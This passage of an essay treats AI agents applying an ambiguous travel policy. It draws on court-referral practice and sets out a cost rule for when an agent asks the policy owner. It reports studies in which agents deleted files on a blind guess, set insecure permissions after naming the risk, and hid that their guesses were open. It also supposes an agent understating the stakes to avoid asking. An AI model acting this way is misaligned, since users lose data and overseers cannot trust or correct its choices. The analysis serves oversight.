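The second row adds importance, which the acte clair test leaves out. The Supreme Court sent *McKesson* to Louisiana partly because the question called for a choice about public policy. Some unclear clauses also require such a choice. If the travel policy pays for "necessary companions", somebody has to decide whether a nursing mother can bring her baby and a carer at the company's expense. An agent may be able to predict the answer, but the head of travel should decide because the decision affects how the company treats parents. Whether to measure a flight by its scheduled or actual time matters much less, because either would work if the agent applies it consistently.

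Under *Erie*, an agent that guesses should predict the owner's answer, even if it thinks another reading is better. For the flight that is scheduled for seven hours and fifty minutes but usually lands half an hour late, the agent may think actual time makes more sense because fatigue depends on how long the trip really takes. But if the head of travel has always used scheduled times to decide who gets a rest day, she would probably do the same here, and the agent should book economy. It should record this as a prediction and list the evidence, so that she can correct it if she disagrees.

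The judge's order of sources also applies to the agent: the owner's rulings on similar points, then her reasons and passing remarks, then the travel desk's practice, and finally other companies' policies. A language model may inadvertently reverse this order, because it was trained on many companies' travel policies and may not have had access to this owner's rulings until someone provided them.

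The American model is riskier for an agent than for a federal court. State courts hear most disputes about state law, so the state's highest court can correct a bad federal guess when the same point reaches it in an ordinary state case. Tennessee's court could comment on the Sixth Circuit's prediction because state judges were dealing with related questions. If one agent makes all of a company's bookings, nobody else is deciding the same questions, and the head of travel will learn about a wrong guess only if a traveller appeals, an auditor finds it, or the agent tells her. A company that lets its agent guess should therefore send her a regular list of the guesses, with the number of bookings that relied on each, so that she can take up the ones that matter.

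## Weighing the cost of a question and acting while it is pending

American federal judges weigh delay and cost, as well as their doubt about state law, when they decide whether to certify a question to a state's highest court. An AI agent can do the same with a short calculation, because a company usually knows roughly how many bookings fall under a clause and what a wrong booking costs.

### A rule with five numbers

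An agent should ask the policy owner when

p × L × n × q > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, L is the loss per wrong case, and n is the number of cases affected before somebody corrects the mistake. q is the chance that the owner answers in time, and c is the cost of asking, mainly the owner's time and the delay.

If the agent doesn't ask, it can expect to lose p × L × n. If it asks, it loses c. With probability q it gets an answer that prevents the first loss, and otherwise it acts on its own reading, as it would have done anyway. Asking therefore prevents an average loss of p × L × n × q, before subtracting c.

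Suppose a question costs €200 and the head of travel answers in time 70% of the time. The company puts the loss from a wrongly booked long trip at €1,500, whether it overpaid or an employee wrongly flew economy. The agent has three doubts:

- Do connecting flights count together? The agent sees a 20% chance that it is wrong and expects 40 such trips before an audit would catch a mistake.
- Does the meal allowance cover a €50 airport lounge pass? The agent again sees a 20% chance that it is wrong, but nobody else is likely to ask for one.
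- Does "employees" in the business-class clause include staff on fixed-term contracts? The agent is 99% sure that it does, and these staff will take 1,000 long trips before an audit.

The table compares the rule with a test based only on doubt, in which the agent asks whenever it estimates at least a 5% chance of being wrong.

| Question | p × L × n × q | Doubt alone | Weighing rule | Lowest p that justifies asking |
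|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting flights | 0.2 × €1,500 × 40 × 0.7 = €8,400 | Ask | Ask | 0.5% |
| Lounge pass | 0.2 × €50 × 1 × 0.7 = €7 | Ask | Don't ask | None |
| Fixed-term staff | 0.01 × €1,500 × 1,000 × 0.7 = €10,500 | Don't ask | Ask | 0.02% |

An agent that decides whether to ask based only on how doubtful it is would spend €200 asking about the lounge pass to save €7, and would skip the question about fixed-term staff, which is worth more than 50 times its cost. If the agent is wrong about those staff, it will be wrong on all 1,000 trips and the company will lose €1.5 million. A company that dislikes large losses therefore has more reason to ask than the average of €10,500 suggests.

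The weighing rule disadvantages people with small claims, though the employee at the airport is as entitled to a correct reading as anyone else. The agent should at least log its doubt and tell her which reading it used so that she can appeal. If it comes to expect 29 or more such requests before anyone would correct it, the question is worth asking.

### Where the rule can mislead

The rule assumes that any answer the agent gets is right, but the head of travel may misread the question or reply in a hurry. If her answers are wrong with probability e, asking lowers the chance of a mistake only from p to e, and the value of the question becomes (p − e) × L × n × q.

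With e at 2%, the question about connecting flights is still worth €7,560. The one about fixed-term staff is now worth minus €10,500, because her answer is more likely to be wrong than the agent's reading, and the agent would apply it 1,000 times. The agent can avoid most of this harm by checking surprising answers. If she replies that fixed-term staff don't qualify, it should state its own reading and ask her to confirm. If she hastily agrees with the agent's reading, that does less harm, because the agent then does what it would have done without asking.

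The number of cases is also easy to get wrong. A refund agent that looks only at the €50 claim in front of it will set n to 1. If 60 such claims arrive each month and the next audit is three months away, n is 180. With the same 20% chance of error, asking the question is worth €1,260.

The rule also uses the same probability of a timely answer for every trip, although an answer that comes too late for one traveller can still help the next. Suppose the fare for one of the 40 connecting trips expires in an hour. The agent estimates a 10% chance of an answer before then and a 90% chance of one in time for the other 39 trips. The question is worth 0.2 × €1,500 × (0.1 + 39 × 0.9), or €10,560. The agent should book this trip on its best reading of the policy and still ask.

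### If the agent estimates its own errors badly

An agent usually has to estimate p itself, and its estimates are unreliable. This affects both tests, but it affects the weighing rule less. If the agent puts the chance of error on connecting flights at 1% when it is really 20%, the question is still worth €420 under the rule, so the agent asks. It would not ask under the test of doubt alone. If the agent greatly overestimates the chance of error on the lounge pass, it still does not bother the head of travel under the rule, because the question is worth at most €35 even if the agent is certain to be wrong.

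The estimate of p affects the decision most when the value of the question is close to its cost, and mistakes in that range cost little. For a clause with a €100 loss, 20 cases and the same 70% chance of an answer, the agent should ask if p is above about 14%. An agent that estimates 10% when the truth is 20% will wrongly decide not to ask, but this costs the company only €80 on average.

The rule fails when an agent sees only one reading and sets p to zero, because the product is then zero however much is at stake. Sampling readings from several models gives a better estimate of p. A company can also set a minimum for p, based on how often the policy owner has overturned readings that the agent called obvious. With a minimum of 1%, the agent would ask whenever L × n exceeded about €28,600, even if the clause seemed clear.

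Somebody other than the agent should supply L and n, preferably from booking records. Otherwise an agent whose developers reward it for finishing without help can avoid asking questions by underestimating the stakes instead of its doubt. Where nobody can sensibly put a number on the harm from a mistake, as with a clause on medical travel, the test of doubt alone is better, with a low threshold.

### Asking too much and asking too little

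The weighing rule is useful only if an agent's questions depend on the case. Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ambig-DS*, using data-science tasks at the drug company Novo Nordisk. They took 112 tasks with clear instructions and made an unclear version of each. In 51 of the unclear versions, the agent could not tell which of two columns to predict. One task originally asked for the number of bicycle rentals, but its unclear version asked for a "value" and offered two columns with meaningless names. The other 61 unclear versions left out how the researchers would score the result.

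Before starting work, each agent could ask one question of under 50 words, which another model with access to the correct information answered. A permissive prompt gave the agent the option to ask. A conservative prompt told it to ask only if it could not work out the answer from the materials, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. The table shows how often three of the five models asked.

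| Model and missing information | Permissive: unclear tasks | Permissive: clear tasks | Conservative: unclear tasks | Conservative: clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, scoring method | 100% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, column to predict | 94% | 65% | 33% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, scoring method | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring method | 100% | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, column to predict | 98% | 51% | 94% | 0% |

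Changing the prompt mostly changed how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku asked questions, whether or not the task was clear. Suppose GPT-5.4 were given 100 tasks, ten of them unclear about scoring. With the permissive prompt, it would ask roughly 88 questions, 78 of them needless. With the conservative prompt, it would guess how all ten unclear tasks were scored. Many needless questions were about style preferences, which accounted for 88% of Claude Haiku's questions on clear tasks with a column to predict.

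Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, since with the conservative prompt it asked about columns in nearly all the cases where it should have and in none where it shouldn't have. Stoisser and colleagues still conclude that no combination of model and prompt was reliable on both kinds of task. A company can run the same comparison on its own agent by pairing each unclear clause with a version the owner has clarified. Both versions are needed, because counting questions only on the unclear clauses would have made the permissive prompt look excellent.

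Answers helped when agents got them. With unclear instructions, GPT-5.4's average score on the column tasks rose from 0.32 to 0.52 when it could ask, compared with 0.61 when the instructions were clear. This improvement is probably a best case, because the answering model was always available and truthful, unlike a real head of travel. The researchers also deliberately removed the information the agent needed, whereas an agent reading a policy can often find evidence in another section.

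An agent that has no way to ask can notice a gap and still present its guess as settled. On the column tasks, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the gap, in its reasoning or code, in 64% of the runs the researchers analysed, but it never told the user that the choice was open to change. None of the five models told the user this in more than 4% of its runs.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, found a similar tendency in agents that operate a desktop computer. Thirty of their 90 tasks are ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder holds two scripts. Agents often guessed which one to run from the file names, without opening either script, and deleted all the files.

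The researchers call this blind goal-directedness, which means pursuing a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. A judge model found it in 80.8% of runs on average across nine models, and in 74.0% on the ambiguous tasks. The agents completed the undesired action in 42.6% of the ambiguous tasks. Adding an instruction to pause and reflect before each step lowered the overall rate from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4, and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. Some agents recognised a risk and went ahead anyway. One wrote that a file permission was insecure, named a safer one and then set the insecure one.

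These percentages don't measure how often agents blunder in ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Even so, a company's instruction to be careful helps but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop.

Clarification also seems to help with business advice. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models 30 management scenarios, with and without a human resolving the ambiguities. Resolving them improved the advice at every level of management, most of all in following stated constraints. Policies consist largely of constraints, so clarification may help with them too.

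All three studies used artificial tasks, so a company needs to measure how often its own agent stops to ask. From its logs, it can work out how many questions the agent asks per hundred decisions, what share of the answers changed what the agent did, and how many times the owner later overturned a reading the agent had adopted without asking. If few answers change what the agent does, that is a sign that it asks too often about small claims. But the question about fixed-term staff was worth asking even though the answer would change nothing 99 times out of 100.

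### What courts do while they wait

An agent's question may take an afternoon to answer, but preliminary references from national courts to the Court of Justice of the European Union took 16.9 months on average in 2025, down from 17.2 months in 2024, according to the Court's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). The Court registered 580 new references and passed another 65 to the General Court. Even without those 65, the number was the highest in five years, according to Gaudissart's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*.

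A national court may still order protective measures while its case is paused, according to training material from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA). Without them, a party could win after 17 months and find the ruling came too late to help.

The Court of Justice relied on this danger in *Factortame* (C-213/89) in 1990. A British law had taken fishing boats with mostly Spanish owners off the British register, and the House of Lords thought English law prevented it from suspending an Act of Parliament while it waited for a ruling. The Court held that a national court must set aside a rule that stops it from granting interim relief, since a reference would otherwise lose much of its effect. It later reached a similar result when borrowers wanted to stop paying loan instalments while a Polish court considered whether their contracts were invalid. Polish law forbade courts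 to order this if the bank was in a special rescue procedure, and the Court held that this bar was incompatible with EU law.

A court that doubts the validity of an EU regulation must meet stricter conditions before suspending a national measure based on that regulation. Under *Zuckerfabrik Süderdithmarschen* (C-143/88, 1991), the court must have serious doubts and refer the question. The applicant must also face serious and irreparable damage before the ruling, and the court must take account of the EU's interest in applying its rules. Purely financial loss doesn't normally count as irreparable, because a later payment can make up for it.

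Some cases cannot wait even with protective measures, for instance when somebody is in detention or a court has to decide where a child will live. The urgent preliminary ruling procedure handles such cases when they concern borders, asylum, or judicial cooperation in civil and criminal matters. Fewer participants submit written observations, which saves time on translation. The procedure took an average of 3.4 months in 2025, according to the annual statistics of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A separate expedited procedure, which is open to other subjects, took 7.4 months.

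The Court grants few requests for its urgent procedure. In 2025, national courts asked for it 32 times, and the Court granted four requests and refused 11, while 16 lapsed before it decided on them. Gaudissart counts 88 cases with a request for one of the two faster procedures, or 10% of all cases brought to the Court. An agent loses nothing by marking every question as urgent, so the policy owner should decide which ones to answer first, based on the deadline stated in each question.

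### What an agent can do while it waits

While a question is pending, an agent can wait, act on a provisional reading, or decide the part of the case that does not depend on the answer. A provisional reading is the interpretation the agent acts on until the ruling arrives.

Waiting is the best choice when it does no harm. If the airline holds both fares until Thursday and the head of travel usually answers within a day, the agent has no reason to act on Monday. Once the fares expire, more waiting may leave the traveller without a seat. The agent should therefore decide in advance what it will do at the deadline, and say so in the question: "If I have no answer by Thursday, I will book a refundable economy ticket." If the deadline passes without an answer, it should record that it acted without a ruling.

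A provisional reading is suitable when the agent can undo its action at low cost. The agent doesn't have to choose the reading it thinks most likely, because a less likely one may be cheaper to reverse. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the head of travel will count the two five-hour flights separately:

- If it books refundable economy and she rules that the flights count together, switching to business class later costs €400 more than booking it today. The expected cost is 20% of €400, or €80.
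- If it books refundable business class and she rules that they count separately, cancelling costs €150. The expected cost is 80% of €150, or €120.

Economy is the better provisional booking here. But if business class is about to sell out, a ruling in the traveller's favour would come too late, and the company would lose the €1,500. The expected cost of booking economy then rises to 20% of €1,500, or €300, so the agent should hold the business seat, even though it still thinks economy is more likely to be the right answer.

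This resembles the courts' concern with irreparable damage, but a company cannot adopt the idea that financial loss can always be repaired. A customer may need a wrongly withheld refund to pay this month's rent, and a ticket price is recoverable only if the airline's conditions allow it. The agent has to check those conditions before it calls a booking reversible.

A provisional reading can easily become permanent, so the agent should mark each booking that relies on one, link it to the pending question and set a date to review it. It should also tell the traveller: "I have booked economy for now. The head of travel is deciding whether your two flights count together." She can then object, or avoid buying an upgrade herself. The *Ambig-DS* results suggest that agents rarely volunteer such a warning, so the company should build it into the confirmation message. When the ruling arrives, the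 agent has to review every marked booking, including those that gave travellers more than the ruling allows. The owner can decide whether to claim anything back.

Deciding the undisputed part often removes most of the pressure to settle the rest quickly. In the example, the hotel and the airport train don't depend on what "flights" means, so the agent can book them at once, as long as it can change them if the flight changes. If the traveller returns on an eleven-hour nonstop flight, she gets business class for that leg under every reading. A refund agent that is sure a customer should get at least €60, but unsure about another €40, can pay the €60 and tell the customer that the rest is pending. Without that notice, the customer may take the €60 as the final decision and give up the rest.

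If no available action is reversible and the loss would be large, the agent should hand the case to a human who can telephone the owner or take responsibility for the choice. It should still leave the question open, because the answer will help in later cases.

### Grouping questions

Half of the 110 references that Italian courts sent in 2025 arrived in February. Gaudissart attributes the high total largely to disputes about removing migrants and to one EU concept, the "safe country of origin". Dozens of judges had cases that depended on much the same point, and each needed an answer. A company with many agents could get a similar surge of questions after it publishes a new policy, since every agent would run into the same unclear clause in the same week.

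Agents can avoid this more easily than judges can. Before an agent asks, it should search the pending questions as well as the past rulings. If another agent has already asked, it should add its booking and the traveller's deadline to that question. Each addition raises n, which may move the question up the owner's list. If the traveller's case differs in a way that might matter, such as a train on the same ticket, the agent should add that too.

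Waiting for an answer to someone else's question can be unfair to the person in the later case. In the facts of C-288/24, the Court of Justice of the European Union describes how Berlin's higher regional court overturned a decision to pause a criminal case in 2023. The Berlin judges accepted that a pause to await the result of a test case could be justified in exceptional cases, but they weighed this against the duty to proceed quickly. An agent that joins a pending question should likewise keep working on its own booking, and choose a provisional reading if its deadline comes first.

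Grouping different questions saves time too. If interrupting the head of travel costs €150 and each question takes another €50 of her time, five separate questions cost €1,000, but one message with all five costs €400, or €80 each. A question worth €120 is therefore worth including in a weekly message but not worth asking alone. Urgent questions should not wait for the weekly message. Each question should be a separate item with its own answer, because a single "yes" to five questions can't be used as a ruling.

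### Limits on the owner's time

The Court's statistics also show how a backlog creates delay. The Court closed 561 references in 2025 and had 772 pending at the end of the year. At that pace it would need about 16.5 months to clear them, close to the 16.9 months that references took on average. The same estimate works for a company. If the head of travel answers ten questions a week and 40 are waiting, a new one will wait about four weeks unless it is answered ahead of the others. With that delay, q is close to zero for most bookings, so even good questions from the agent are no longer useful.

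The cost c therefore depends on how busy she is. Once her time is full, an extra question costs what the company loses by delaying another. If she can answer ten a week and the tenth most valuable is worth €900, the agent should not add a new question worth €500 to her list, even though that is more than the €200 an interruption costs. The agent should rank pending questions by their value per minute of her time. A question that affects 1,000 bookings and needs a one-line reply should come before one that affects 20 and needs a meeting, even if the second arrived earlier.

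Some questions will stay at the bottom of the ranking for months. The agent should keep acting on its provisional readings for these questions, recalculate their value as more cases arrive, and send the owner a list of the oldest. This matters most for small claims, because each is worth little and a company could otherwise ignore them forever.

The Court has also found ways to spend less effort on each reference. It passes references on some subjects to the General Court, and in 2025 it closed 12% of references by short orders instead of judgments. An Advocate General gave an opinion in 36% of the references closed that year, compared with 42% in 2024. Gaudissart attributes the fall in opinions across all types of case mainly to a lack of new points of law.

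A head of travel can do much the same. She can let a deputy rule on hotels and meals while she keeps the decisions on business class, as long as the agents know who has authority over which clause. She can answer a repeated question with a link to her earlier ruling. If agents keep asking about one clause, rewriting it is probably the best use of her time.
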